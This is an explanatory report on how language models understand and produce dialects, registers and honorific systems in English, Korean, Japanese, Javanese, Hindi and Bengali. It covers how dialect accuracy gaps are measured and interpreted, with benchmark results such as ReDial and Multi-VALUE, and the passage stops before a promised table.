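# How well language models handle dialects, honorifics and culturally specific expressions

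## Dialects, registers and honorifics, and how a language model processes them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from very large amounts of writing. People ask these models questions and request letters, translations and code in whatever form of their language they normally use. That form varies by region, social group and occasion, and in many parts of the world by the standing of the people in the conversation. Researchers test how well models handle this variation mostly by giving a model the same content in two forms and comparing its responses.

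One such pair comes from *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, for which Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired speakers of African American English (AAE) to rewrite existing reasoning problems in their own dialect. In this problem, a boy is saving for a school trip that costs $300, and the school will pay half. The question is "How much money is John missing if he has $50" in Standard American English (SAE) and "How much money John be missin' if he got $50" in AAE. The answer to both is $100, so if a model gets only the SAE version right, something other than arithmetic caused the error.

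Korean also requires a language model to choose verb endings that suit the relationship between the speakers. *Building Korean Linguistic Resource for NLU Data Generation* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) includes *nuga damdanghamnikka?* and *nuga damdanghae?* among its forms for banking requests. A customer could use either to ask who handles new accounts, since both mean "who is responsible?" The ending *-mnikka* suits a formal exchange between strangers, while the bare *-hae* suits close friends. A bank's assistant that used *-hae* to a customer would give offence even if its answer were correct.

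### Dialect, register and honorific

A dialect is a variety of a language used in a particular region or social group. The standard variety, such as SAE, is the one that schools teach and officials write. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) adds to this definition that governments and schools favour the standard, which gives its speakers better chances in life than other speakers. A dialect is called non-standard because it lacks that backing, not because its grammar is worse.

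AAE, also called African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language, is the non-standard dialect that appears most often in research on language models. Lin and colleagues estimate that it has around 33 million speakers worldwide, including roughly 80% of African Americans in the United States. Any such estimate depends on who counts as a speaker. The *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS Online, an atlas of language structures, describes some people who grow up with it as their native variety and others who use it only in certain close networks.

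A register is a way of speaking or writing that fits a situation. The same person's register can change with the occasion, even though their background doesn't. For example, an engineer might write "please find the report attached" to a client and "here's that report" to a colleague.

An honorific is a word or grammatical form that marks respect for someone. English has titles such as "Mr" and "Sir", but speakers can omit them without making a grammatical mistake. In Korean, Japanese, Javanese, Hindi and Bengali, ordinary verbs and pronouns mark respect. When a language has fixed grades of respect, each grade is called an honorific level.

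As a working rule, dialect depends on who is speaking, register on the situation, and honorifics on the relationship. These categories overlap in actual speech. Many AAE speakers switch to SAE at work, so a change of dialect can also be a change of register, and a Korean newsreader uses formal endings with an audience of strangers because the occasion calls for them. The distinction still matters in test design, because a dialect question has a right answer regardless of whom the speaker is addressing, while an honorific form can be marked right or wrong only if the test specifies the relationship or the level to use.

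### Dialects have rules

People who know only SAE often hear AAE as SAE with errors. ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a guide that pairs descriptions of AAE features with recorded speech, treats AAE as a system with its own rules. AAE speakers observe limits that a careless speaker of SAE would not.

The zero copula is the omission of "is" or "are". Green, in *African American English / Predicative noun phrases*, lists both "She a teacher" and "She is a teacher" as AAE, but keeps the verb in "I'm happy". According to ORAAL, AAE speakers can drop the verb where SAE has "is" or "are", but never where it has "am", so "I coming over" is ungrammatical in AAE, as it is in SAE. Speakers of some other American varieties, especially Southern English, can also drop "are", but dropping "is" distinguishes AAE from those varieties.

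Negative concord is the use of several negative words to express a single negation. "No game don't last all night" means that no game lasts all night. A reader who applied the rule that two negatives cancel out would conclude that every game does, and that mistake would lead to a wrong answer in a logic problem. Many vernacular dialects of English share this feature, though ORAAL notes that AAE speakers can also carry the negation across more than one clause.

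In a feature called existential "it", AAE speakers use "it" where SAE speakers use "there", so "It's a fly on my back" means "There's a fly on my back". The same sentence is also grammatical in SAE, where it would identify what the thing is, so a reader can only distinguish the two meanings from context. Features combine freely, as in APiCS Online's example "Sometimes it didn't have no chalk, no book, no teacher", which has both existential "it" and negative concord.

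Some AAE forms look like mistakes in SAE, but correcting them would change their meaning. "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, not that she is singing now, because "be" marks a habit. AAE also varies among its speakers, so any AAE test set samples only some people's usage. According to APiCS Online, speakers in southwest Louisiana may share patterns with Louisiana Creole that AAE speakers elsewhere do not use.

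### Respect for the listener and for the person spoken about

Some honorific forms mark respect for the listener, whatever the topic. Others mark respect for the person the sentence is about, who may not be present. The difference is easy to miss when the listener is also the subject, as when a waiter asks a guest whether she would like to sit down. It is clearer when a pupil tells a friend that the teacher has arrived, because the pupil needs to show respect for the teacher but not for the friend.

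Korean marks the two kinds of respect in different parts of the verb. The sentence ending depends on the listener. Yoon and colleagues list six styles of ending, two of which are going out of use. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a test of assistants for Korean cars, uses three of the six, which cover most of what a model needs in everyday conversation.

| Level | "Who is responsible?" | Typical use |
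|---|---|---|
| hae | *nuga damdanghae?* | close friends, children |
| haeyo | *nuga damdanghaeyo?* | polite everyday talk |
| hapsyo | *nuga damdanghamnikka?* | formal service, business, announcements |

A separate marker, *-(eu)si*, shows respect for the subject and attaches to the verb stem before the ending. *Foundations and Evaluations in NLP* (2025) notes that a Korean verb can take up to seven suffixes in a fixed order, so one verb can carry both the marker and the ending. The pupil in the example above says *osyeosseo*, "came", with *-si* for the teacher and a plain hae ending for the friend. The same pupil would say *wasseoyo* to tell the teacher that a younger brother has come, with a polite ending and no *-si*.

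Japanese grammar traditionally divides honorific speech into three types. *J-UNIMORPH* (Matsuzaki, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of Japanese verb forms, gives examples of each. The polite form, which ends in *-desu* or *-masu*, shows politeness to the listener or reader. For example, *iku* ("go") becomes *ikimasu*. The respectful form raises the person who is going, and replaces *iku* with another verb, *irassharu*. The humble form lowers the speaker, or the speaker's own group, relative to the person who deserves respect, and can use the verb *ukagau*. Polite endings can be combined with either the respectful or the humble form, as in *irasshaimasu*.

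"Group" is the hard part because the boss's group depends on who is listening. An employee uses respectful verbs for the boss's actions when talking with colleagues, but in front of a customer the boss counts as part of the employee's side, so the employee uses humble verbs for the same actions. A model therefore cannot choose the form from the boss's rank alone. A word list would not be enough either, because plain and humble verbs correspond many to many. *Ukagau* can replace the verbs for "come", "go" and "ask", and *iku* has three humble substitutes. Matsuzaki and colleagues list twenty ways of telling someone to eat or not to eat, from a blunt order to an elaborately polite request.

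More than 98 million people speak Javanese, and its present-day honorific system has four levels. *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?* (2025), by Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues, gives the same sentence at all four levels. In the sentence, Mbak Srini ("Mbak" is a title for a young woman) eats pecel (vegetables with peanut sauce) from a pincuk (a folded banana leaf).

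| Level | "Mbak Srini ate pecel" | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| ngoko | *Mbak Srini mangan pecel ajange pincuk* | between equals, or to someone of lower status |
| ngoko alus | *Mbak Srini dhahar pecel ambenge pincuk* | informal, with some respect |
| krama | *Mbak Srini nedha pecel ajangipun pincuk* | to a superior or a stranger |
| krama alus | *Mbak Srini dhahar pecel ambengipun pincuk* | to someone of much higher status, or on very formal occasions |

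The sentences seem to reflect two choices, rather than the single scale from most informal to most refined that Farhansyah and colleagues present. The suffix on the word for the dish depends on the listener, and is *-e* at both ngoko levels and *-ipun* at both krama levels. The verb *dhahar*, used at both alus levels, honours Srini, who is eating. Ngoko alus thus lets a speaker be casual with a friend and respectful about somebody else. One test scenario in the same work fits this reading. Two peers discuss what the father of one of them ate that day, and ngoko alus is the correct level for both speakers.

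Hindi and Bengali each have three grades of "you" (*tū*, *tum* and *āp* in Hindi; *tui*, *tumi* and *āpni* in Bengali), with verb forms to match. They also grade "he" and "she", which matters whenever a model writes about a person. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which compares Wikipedia articles with the output of language models, lists the forms. In Hindi, a respected man is *ve*, which also means "they", and takes a plural verb, as in *karte hain*, "does". The plain pronoun is *vah*, with a singular verb, *karta hai*. In Bengali, the honorific pronoun is *tini* and the plain one is *shey*; "says" is *bolen* in the honorific form and *bole* in the plain form. The verb often shows which form is meant even where the pronoun is ambiguous. Someone writing an encyclopaedia entry about a person in either language has to decide, usually within a sentence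 or two, whether to use the respectful form.

### How developers make a language model, and how people use it

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Developers derive the list from a large sample of writing, so common spellings tend to become single tokens and uncommon ones break into pieces. In Yang's example, "building" is one token, while "buildin'" might be split into "build", "in" and an apostrophe. Many researchers have suspected that this splitting is one cause of poor results on dialect.

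Pretraining is the longest stage. The model receives text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its penalty, or loss, depends on the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over the *n* predictions in the text:

loss = −(1/*n*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for the right token gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The model adapts to the forms in its training text in whatever proportions they occur, and nobody has to tell it which variety is standard. Those proportions can be very uneven. Farhansyah and colleagues found that most existing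 collections of Javanese text are badly balanced across the four levels. Developers can later resume the same procedure on new material, such as a large body of dialect writing, which is called continual pretraining.

After pretraining, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of requests with good answers, which adjusts its parameters so that it tends to give answers of that kind. A smaller fine-tuning run on specialised examples can teach a narrower skill, such as rewriting ngoko sentences in krama.

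Many developers then add a reward model. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and the reward model learns to predict those preferences as a score. The main model produces many answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. This spares developers from writing a rule for every quality they want. But if the reward model scores one language variety higher than another, the main model can pick up that bias, whether or not anyone intended it.

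A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. The model responds to a prompt, which contains the user's question, the conversation so far and often a standing instruction from the company that runs the service, such as "reply in haeyo". A user can also ask the model to reason step by step before it answers. Prompting takes little effort and anyone can do it, but its effect ends with the conversation.

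### Four abilities that the studies test

Claims that a model "handles" a dialect or an honorific system can refer to quite different abilities. One is understanding what someone wrote in that variety. The school-trip problem is a clean test of this ability because the correct answer is the same number in SAE and AAE.

A person can understand a dialect without being able to speak it, so producing a variety is a separate skill. When a model produces one, it is told which form to use and must keep to it. Jeong and colleagues assign the car assistant a level and check the ending of every sentence in its reply. If one sentence is at the wrong level, the whole reply fails on that measure. Farhansyah and colleagues ask models to rewrite a Javanese sentence from one level into another.

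A model must also infer from the speakers' relationship when to use each form, without being told which one. In another of the Javanese scenarios, a grandchild hands a grandmother her glasses, and the correct dialogue has the child speaking krama alus and the grandmother answering in ngoko. A model could produce flawless sentences at both levels and still assign them to the wrong speakers.

A model that always answers in SAE may disappoint a user who would have liked a reply in AAE, but its sentences are still acceptable English. Korean has no such neutral option, because the ending of almost every full sentence marks a speech level. This helps explain why research on dialect concentrates on the model's input, while research on honorifics concentrates on its output.

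The last of the four is treating speakers fairly, which concerns the person behind the text. A model may interpret an AAE message correctly but answer it more curtly than the same message in SAE, or, if asked to assess the writer, rate them as less intelligent or less employable. Lin and colleagues apply the word "fairness" to a difference in accuracy on reasoning problems, because the dialect speaker gets worse service. That is a reasonable use, but a drop in accuracy and a low rating of the speaker are separate faults, and a developer could easily fix one without fixing the other.

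## How a dialect gap is measured

If a model solves the school-trip problem in SAE but fails it in AAE, that is only weak evidence that the dialect caused the failure. Many kinds of rewording can cause errors, and some models answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Researchers therefore test a model on hundreds or thousands of matched pairs. Each pair is one question written in two varieties, meant to differ in form but not in meaning. The dialect gap is the model's score on the standard versions minus its score on the dialect versions.

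### The matched-pair test

The test usually begins with a benchmark, a published set of questions with known answers, written in the standard variety. A person or a program produces a dialect version of each question, and someone checks that the answer has stayed the same. The tester gives the model the two versions in separate conversations, with identical instructions and settings, and marks both replies against the same answer key. For each pair, the model gets both versions right, only the standard one, only the dialect one, or neither.

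Testers also try to keep random variation out of the comparison. Lin and colleagues set their models to always choose the most probable token, but this does not guarantee repeatable answers. In *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, a study of Korean regional dialects, Han (2026) could not reproduce output exactly at this setting and reported the median of three runs.

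Pairing matters because some questions are much harder than others. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used rules to convert multiple-choice questions into six dialects. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4o-mini scored 71.5% on 11,672 questions in SAE and 65.4% in Chicano English on the 6,772 questions that the rules had altered. Of the altered questions that the model got right in SAE, it got 95.2% right in Chicano English. Its SAE score on the altered questions was therefore at most 68.7% (65.4 divided by 0.952), so the gap on the same questions was at most 3.3 points. At least 2.8 points of the 6.1-point difference between the reported scores came from comparing different sets of questions.

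### Four ways to obtain the dialect side

Rewriting by speakers costs the most and probably comes closest to real usage. Lin and colleagues' 13 writers checked each other's versions for naturalness, and those with a computer science background rewrote the programming questions. People who did not speak AAE then checked that the rewrites kept the essential information, and GPT-4o flagged doubtful items for a person to inspect. However, only one person rewrote each question, so its wording reflects one person's AAE. Any large set also picks up handling errors. When Yang reused these questions, an automatic replacement of function names had overwritten an ordinary word in some of them, and fifteen of the planning questions were duplicates.

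Conversion by rule takes so little work that researchers can apply it to almost any benchmark. The most widely used tool is *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022), a program with 189 rules that turns SAE into 50 varieties of English. The rules come from eWAVE, the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English, in which 87 linguists recorded which of 235 grammatical features occur in each of 75 varieties and how common they are. The program labels the grammatical role of every word, finds structures that a rule applies to, and rewrites them. In an example from Pan and colleagues, the zero copula rule turns "She is always studying" into "She always studying", and adding the rule for habitual "be" produces "She always be studying". The program inserts a feature wherever it fits if eWAVE lists it as obligatory in the dialect, 60% of the time if it is of middling frequency, and 30%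 of the time if it is rare. It leaves out features that eWAVE lists as absent or has no information on.

Ziems and colleagues had 72 speakers of ten dialects mark ungrammatical changes in about 19,000 sentence pairs. Of the 92 rules with enough judgements, 74 were right more than 95% of the time. Whole sentences were right less often because errors accumulate. A sentence with eight independent changes, each right 95% of the time, has a 66% chance of containing no errors. Speakers accepted 82.7% of the altered questions in Chicano English and 66.1% in Indian English, where the rules make more changes per sentence. Only one of the 72 speakers judged urban AAE, so there is limited evidence that the rules are right for the dialect researchers test most.

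Multi-VALUE's rules also don't change vocabulary, and they use the spellings linguists chose when transcribing speech. Much of what speakers change when they rewrite a question isn't grammar. In one of Lin and colleagues' AAE versions of an SAE programming question, "encode the answer" became "wrap it up", which no Multi-VALUE rule would produce.

Some researchers ask a language model to do the conversion because it can handle vocabulary and phrasing. *DialectLLM* (2026) combines the two approaches: a model writes guidelines and examples for eWAVE features, and linguists help to refine them. The danger is that the model's version of a dialect may not match how people use it. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) asked three models for AAE interviews and tweets and compared them with real ones. Negative concord appeared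 in about 515 of every 10,000 sentences in the real interviews, but only 23 of every 10,000 in GPT-4o-mini's. In tweets, Llama-3-8B used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did. The generated interviews also relied on stereotypes such as absent fathers and neighbourhood violence, but this matters less for conversion because the original question supplies the content.

*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) found that judges rated AAE written by language models about as highly as AAE written by people, and on average did not find it mocking. This more favourable result can be true even if the model-written texts as a whole contain far too little negative concord, because a reader judges one text at a time and may find each of them plausible. A test set needs dialect features in the right proportions as well as plausible sentences. It also needs some independence from the model being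 tested, since a model may easily understand dialect that it or a closely related model wrote.

The last approach starts from text that people wrote for their own purposes and adds a standard version. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) distinguishes resources that begin with SAE from those that begin with AAE. A widely used example of the second kind is a 2020 collection by Groenwold and colleagues, which pairs 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE versions written by online workers. The AAE is authentic, but the SAE is written to match it, so a worker who tidies up the tone or misreads a phrase makes the pair inaccurate. One check is to translate the SAE version back into AAE and see whether the meaning has shifted, although a translator can hide the error by guessing what the original said.

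Natural text has other drawbacks. Tweets seldom have a right answer, so they are better for testing consistency (such as whether a model detects the same sentiment in both versions) than accuracy. Researchers who collect natural text often infer a writer's dialect from location without confirming it. Natural text can also contain few dialect features. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, sampled 100 five-turn excerpts from interviews in which AAE speakers talked to an African American interviewer they knew well, and 37 contained none of five well-known AAE features.

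These faults can make the measured gap too large or too small, so a gap measured by rule can't be treated as a minimum or a maximum. Ziems and colleagues found that BERT, an early language model, scored 77.2 on a reading test in SAE, 70.8 on the rule-converted Indian English version, and 72.3 once speakers had corrected or removed the bad conversions. The raw rules therefore overstated the loss by about 30%. For AAE, Lin and colleagues found that rule-converted questions lowered scores less than speakers' rewrites did, even at the highest density of dialect features. Rules can insert more dialect grammar than speakers use and also miss the phrasing that causes trouble, and which error is larger depends on the dialect.

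### Points, ratios and a significance test

The following figures are invented. A tester puts 1,000 matched pairs to a model.

| | Dialect version right | Dialect version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version right | 800 | 60 |
| Standard version wrong | 25 | 115 |

The model got 860 standard versions right (800 + 60) and 825 dialect versions (800 + 25), so its accuracy is 86.0% in the standard variety and 82.5% in the dialect. If *S* and *D* stand for these two accuracies, the usual measures are:

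gap in points = *S* − *D* = 86.0 − 82.5 = 3.5

relative loss = (*S* − *D*) / *S* = 3.5 / 86.0 = 4.1%

error ratio = (100 − *D*) / (100 − *S*) = 17.5 / 14.0 = 1.25

The error ratio means that a dialect user gets 25% more wrong answers than a user of the standard variety. All three measures describe the same results, so a writer can make the gap look larger or smaller by choosing which one to report.

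The choice of measure matters most when a model scores close to perfect. Yang tested several models on SAE and AAE reasoning questions in 2026, and two of the results show how much the measures can differ.

| | Standard | Dialect | Gap in points | Relative loss | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning step by step | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 | 3.4% | 1.35 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, answering directly | 41.5% | 36.2% | 5.2 | 12.6% | 1.09 |

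The small Llama model has the larger dialect gap when measured in points or relative loss, but GPT-5.5 has the larger gap when measured by error ratio. GPT-5.5 makes few mistakes in SAE, so three extra mistakes per hundred questions are a large proportional increase, whereas the Llama model fails most questions in either variety. As models improve, the gap in points can shrink while the error ratio grows. If a model's accuracy rose from 90% in SAE and 85% in AAE to 99% and 98%, its gap would fall from five points to one, but its error ratio would rise from 1.5 to 2. When there are very few errors, a handful of questions can double the ratio, so it is best to report both accuracies with it.

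To find out whether a gap could be luck, testers commonly use McNemar's test. It ignores the 915 pairs in which the model did equally well or badly on both versions, because they contain no information about which variety it handles better. That leaves 85 pairs. If dialect made no difference, they should split about evenly, but here they split 60 to 25. The statistic is the squared difference divided by the sum:

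(60 − 25)² / (60 + 25) = 1,225 / 85 ≈ 14.4

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value of 14.4 or more roughly once in 7,000 tests. If the tester had treated the results as two unrelated sets of 1,000 questions, the statistic would have been about 4.6, just above 3.84. Pairing the questions removes most of the noise from their varying difficulty. The same data give a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about 1.7 to 5.3 points, so the existence of a gap is much more certain than its size.

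Testing twenty models will produce one "significant" gap by luck, on average, even if none exists. Lin and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni correction to guard against this. It requires stronger evidence from each result as the number of tests grows. McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but 13 people wrote more than 1,200 of them, around 90 each, and the correction does not account for this. A significant result therefore supports the claim that the gap would persist with more questions by the same writers, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen with other writers.

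Some studies score a model only on the questions it got right in the standard variety. In the invented example this leaves 860 questions, of which the model got 800 right in dialect, a drop of 7.0 points instead of 3.5. The 25 questions it got right only in dialect are not counted. The distortion can be large for a weak model. Pan and colleagues found that Gemma-2B scored 34.1% on MMLU in both SAE and Singaporean English, but on the questions it had answered correctly in SAE, its score fell by 21.6 points in Singaporean English. Guessing alone would score about 25% on this test, so many of those correct answers were probably lucky, and any rewording would have turned some of them wrong. Pan and colleagues preferred this measure because it isolates questions that a model has shown it can answer. That is reasonable for a strong model, but the measure creates a false gap for a model that guesses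 a lot.

### From a score gap to worse service

Most people who read about a dialect gap conclude that a model serves speakers of that dialect worse. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The two versions of each question mean the same.
2. The dialect versions resemble what speakers type to a chatbot.
3. The loss comes from the dialect, and not from unfamiliar spelling or errors in conversion.
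4. The task matters to the people who use the model.

Yang used an embedding model to test whether paired texts mean the same thing. The model represents each text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a scale where identical texts score 1, SAE sentences and their rule-converted versions scored above 0.98, and AAE tweets and their human-written SAE versions scored 0.92. Unrelated documents averaged 0.41. The test rules out gross mismatches but can miss small changes in meaning. Tweets with 5% of their characters swapped at random scored 0.956, higher than the human rewrites, and changing a single number in a maths problem could change the answer without affecting the score much.

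Human checks catch more problems, but Lin and colleagues' error analysis still mentions AAE phrases with unclear quantities, such as "half as much as he be runnin'". If other AAE speakers would also hesitate over that phrase, the rewrite is at fault, not the model. The answer key comes from the SAE question, so any ambiguity the rewriter introduces counts against the dialect score. Having other speakers of the dialect solve the rewritten questions would show whether the rewrite or the model is at fault.

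The premise about what speakers type is the hardest to defend. Few people send a chatbot a formal logic puzzle in dense AAE, and many speakers would switch to the standard variety when writing to a machine. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that speakers may write their dialect with spellings and typing errors that the rules don't produce. The problem is worse for varieties without a fixed spelling. *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026) describes one such variety, South Tyrolean German, which about 300,000 people use in everyday speech and widely in informal writing. A test that spells each question only one way cannot represent all the ways they would write it.

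The usual reply is that having to switch out of a dialect is itself a harm. If people avoid their dialect because the model handles it badly, its absence from their messages is a sign of the problem, and Lin and colleagues cite research that describes this pressure on AAE speakers. This reply is sound, but it means that a score gap estimates how much performance speakers would lose if they used dialect features as often as the test does. The average loss over the messages they actually send could be much smaller.

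Two studies give better evidence on whether dialect is responsible for the drop in performance. Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the SAE questions until their perplexity matched that of the AAE ones. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the model's loss, and is higher for text that is harder to predict. Before the errors were added, Llama-3.1-70B's perplexity averaged 9.4 on the SAE questions and 17.5 on the AAE ones. At matching levels of perplexity, Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium still did better on misspelled SAE than on AAE. Yang's results agree. Putting the questions into AAE lowered the models' accuracy by 3.09 points, while random changes to characters and translation into other languages lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23 points. Deleting 15% of the characters made the questions harder to predict than putting them into AAE did, but lowered accuracy less.

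Memorisation is another possible cause. Training data may include the published benchmark questions, in which case any rewording can stop the model from recalling a memorised answer. Misspelling the questions does not control for this, because the original wording is still recognisable. Translation is an inexpensive partial control because it replaces every word, but translated benchmarks may also be in the training data. A stricter control would be to have SAE speakers rewrite each question in their own words and to subtract any resulting drop in score from the dialect gap.

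If the conversion introduced errors, part of the gap is an artefact that real users would never encounter. If the gap comes from spellings that speakers really use, such as "buildin'", models still serve those speakers worse, and identifying spelling as the cause affects only the choice of remedy.

To show that their tasks matter, Lin and colleagues point out that programming requests are the third most frequent kind in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. That supports their coding questions more than their logic puzzles. Pan and colleagues defend multiple-choice questions by arguing that they are easy, so the gap on harder tasks may be at least as large. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and a typical user's request has no answer options. In the invented example, a gap of 3.5 points means one more wrong answer in about every 29 questions. A wrong answer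 about the dose of a medicine can do more harm than one about a pub quiz, but a benchmark counts both the same. Platzgummer and colleagues argue that evaluation should begin with what a speech community needs. They also propose requiring developers to report dialect gaps, though the relevance of those figures would depend on the questions used to measure them.

### Measuring text that a model writes

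There are many good ways to put a sentence into a dialect, so testers can't score a model's dialect writing by checking it against a single right answer, as they can with a maths problem. The easiest measure to run is an overlap score, which compares the model's text with a reference written by a person. BLEU counts the word sequences the two share, and chrF counts shared character sequences.

Overlap scores can reward a model for copying its input. In an invented example, a model has to put "She is always at work on Mondays" into AAE, and the reference is "She always be at work on Mondays". A model that copies the SAE sentence matches six of its seven words to the reference, including the run "at work on Mondays". A model that writes "She be at her job Mondays" has produced AAE but scores lower, because only four of its six words match and the longest shared run is "be at". Han cites earlier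 work on Korean dialect translation that ran into this problem and replaced overlap with direct measures of dialect use. *Vuyko Mistral* (2025), which trains models to write the Hutsul dialect of Ukrainian, makes the related criticism that BLEU and a version of chrF often penalise valid variation.

Counting dialect words directly creates a different trap, which Han demonstrated. The study trained one model on real Korean dialect and others on synthetic dialect made by rules, and asked how much of the benefit of real data the synthetic data recovered:

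recovery = (synthetic − untrained) / (real − untrained)

On a score that counts known regional words, the best model trained on synthetic data scored 0.133, compared with 0.034 for the same model without dialect training and 0.141 with real data. Synthetic data therefore recovered 92% of the gain from real data. On a score for matching the right region, synthetic data appeared to beat real data, with a recovery of 119%. But the conversion rules used to make the synthetic data could insert every word on the scoring list. Han then withheld a fifth of the words from the rules, trained another model of the same size, and scored it only on the withheld words. Recovery was 8.1%, compared with 91.8% for a model whose rules had included those words. Three measures that did not use the list barely changed. The original score had mostly measured whether the model had learned the words on the list.

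A classifier, which is a program trained to detect dialect features, does not depend on a word list, but it makes mistakes. Its recall is the share of real features that it finds, and its precision is the share of its detections that are real. De Timmerman and colleagues asked language models to detect five AAE features in the interviews. GPT-4.1 mini had an average recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.51, so about half of its detections were false. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better when it reasoned first, with a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.74. The researchers nevertheless used an older specialised classifier, with a recall of only 0.70, to count features in text that these models had written, because it had no connection to them. A detector that misses features equally often in human and machine text can still be used to compare the two, even if both measured rates are too low.

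Testers need people who speak the dialect to judge whether a sentence sounds right, because counting dialect features can't show this. Even speakers disagree, though. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three native speakers agreed on 91.3% of items when judging whether two versions had the same meaning, but on 79.6% when judging whether machine-written AAE sounded natural. Relying on a single judge is riskier. De Timmerman and colleagues had one linguist, who was not an AAE speaker, choose the better of two continuations of a conversation. The linguist chose the longer one in 72% of the decided cases, so the results may partly reflect a preference for length.

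An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, is cheap and can grade many outputs without fatigue, but it may share the bias towards standard forms that the test is meant to detect. *Vuyko Mistral* used GPT-4o as a judge and warns that it may favour standard Ukrainian. *DiaLLM* (2026) used a judge from outside the model families it tested, and also had two native or near-native speakers of each dialect compare the same kinds of output without knowing which model had written them.

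## Understanding questions asked in non-standard English

Language models answer a question less accurately when it is asked in a non-standard variety of English than in Standard American English (SAE). Most measured gaps are between one and twelve percentage points. The size of the gap depends on the task, the model and how the questions were converted between varieties, and some of the largest reported gaps turn out to be smaller when examined closely.

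### Reasoning problems in speakers' own words

The most direct evidence comes from ReDial, the set of 1,216 matched pairs that Lin and colleagues commissioned from AAE speakers. It contains 314 programming tasks, 362 logic puzzles, 300 maths word problems and 240 planning problems. The planning problems test what the researchers call integrated reasoning, which combines logic, arithmetic and a search for the best order of steps.

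In one planning problem, someone going fishing drives to a shop (10 minutes), compares poles (30), buys a pole (5) and bait (5), drives to a lake (20) and rents a boat (15). The question asks for the shortest possible time, given unlimited resources, and the AAE version is worded "What the shortest time be to knock this task out?" The two purchases can happen at once, so the answer is 10 + 30 + 5 + 20 + 15 = 80 minutes. A model that adds up every step answers 85.

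Between September and December 2024, Lin and colleagues tested 13 models on the pairs. Every model scored lower in AAE, and only Llama-3-8B's drop was small enough that it could be due to chance. When the models answered directly, average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. The largest drop was in planning, from 30.2% to 21.2%. Accuracy fell by 6.9 points in programming, 6.2 in maths and 5.8 in logic. The table shows results for nine of the models.

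| Model | SAE, direct | AAE, direct | Gap, direct | Gap, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | 67.8% | 61.2% | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.1% | 46.0% | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Phi-3 Small | 53.0% | 42.1% | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
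| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.8% | 27.4% | 11.4 | 8.6 |

Most of GPT-4o's 11.6-point gap comes from planning, where its accuracy fell from 78.3% in SAE to 31.2% in AAE. Planning accounts for about 113 of the roughly 141 extra failures in the whole benchmark. On the other three tasks together, the gap was only 2.9 points. When the researchers told GPT-4o to reason step by step, the planning gap shrank from 47 points to 10. Without that instruction, GPT-4o may have worked through the problems step by step less often in AAE than in SAE.

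Llama-3.1-70B shows the opposite pattern on GSM8K, one of the two maths sources, with 68.0% correct in SAE and 92.0% in AAE. The model is unlikely to understand AAE that much better. The rewriters put the instructions into AAE along with the problem, so the new wording could affect how a model answers as well as what it understands. A large gap on a single task therefore needs further checking before anyone attributes it to dialect grammar.

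Some of the errors are plainly failures of understanding. One maths question describes a series with 8 books and 10 films and asks how many more films than books there are, "if you read 19 books and watched 61 movies". The answer is 2, and the last clause is irrelevant. GPT-4o ignored such distractions in SAE but not in AAE. In programming, it took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general remark, although the user was specifying the function's name. Otherwise correct code fails the automatic tests if the function has the wrong name.

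Other errors may come from how the question was rewritten. Lin and colleagues describe GPT-4o getting stuck on a problem in which a baker sold 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday. In the AAE version, the baker then sells "15 more boxes of apple pie" on Sunday. They blame the model for comparing Sunday with Saturday, but that is the natural reading of the sentence. Since it contradicts the figure of 4, a human reader would probably get stuck too.

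### Converting one feature at a time

Converting questions by rule can show which features of a dialect cause problems, whereas speakers' rewrites can't because they change many things at once. Pan and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to convert questions from BoolQ (yes/no questions that people typed into Google), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU into six varieties of English. They left the answer options and any supporting passage in SAE, and tested Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's change in accuracy over all the questions, including those that the rules left unchanged.

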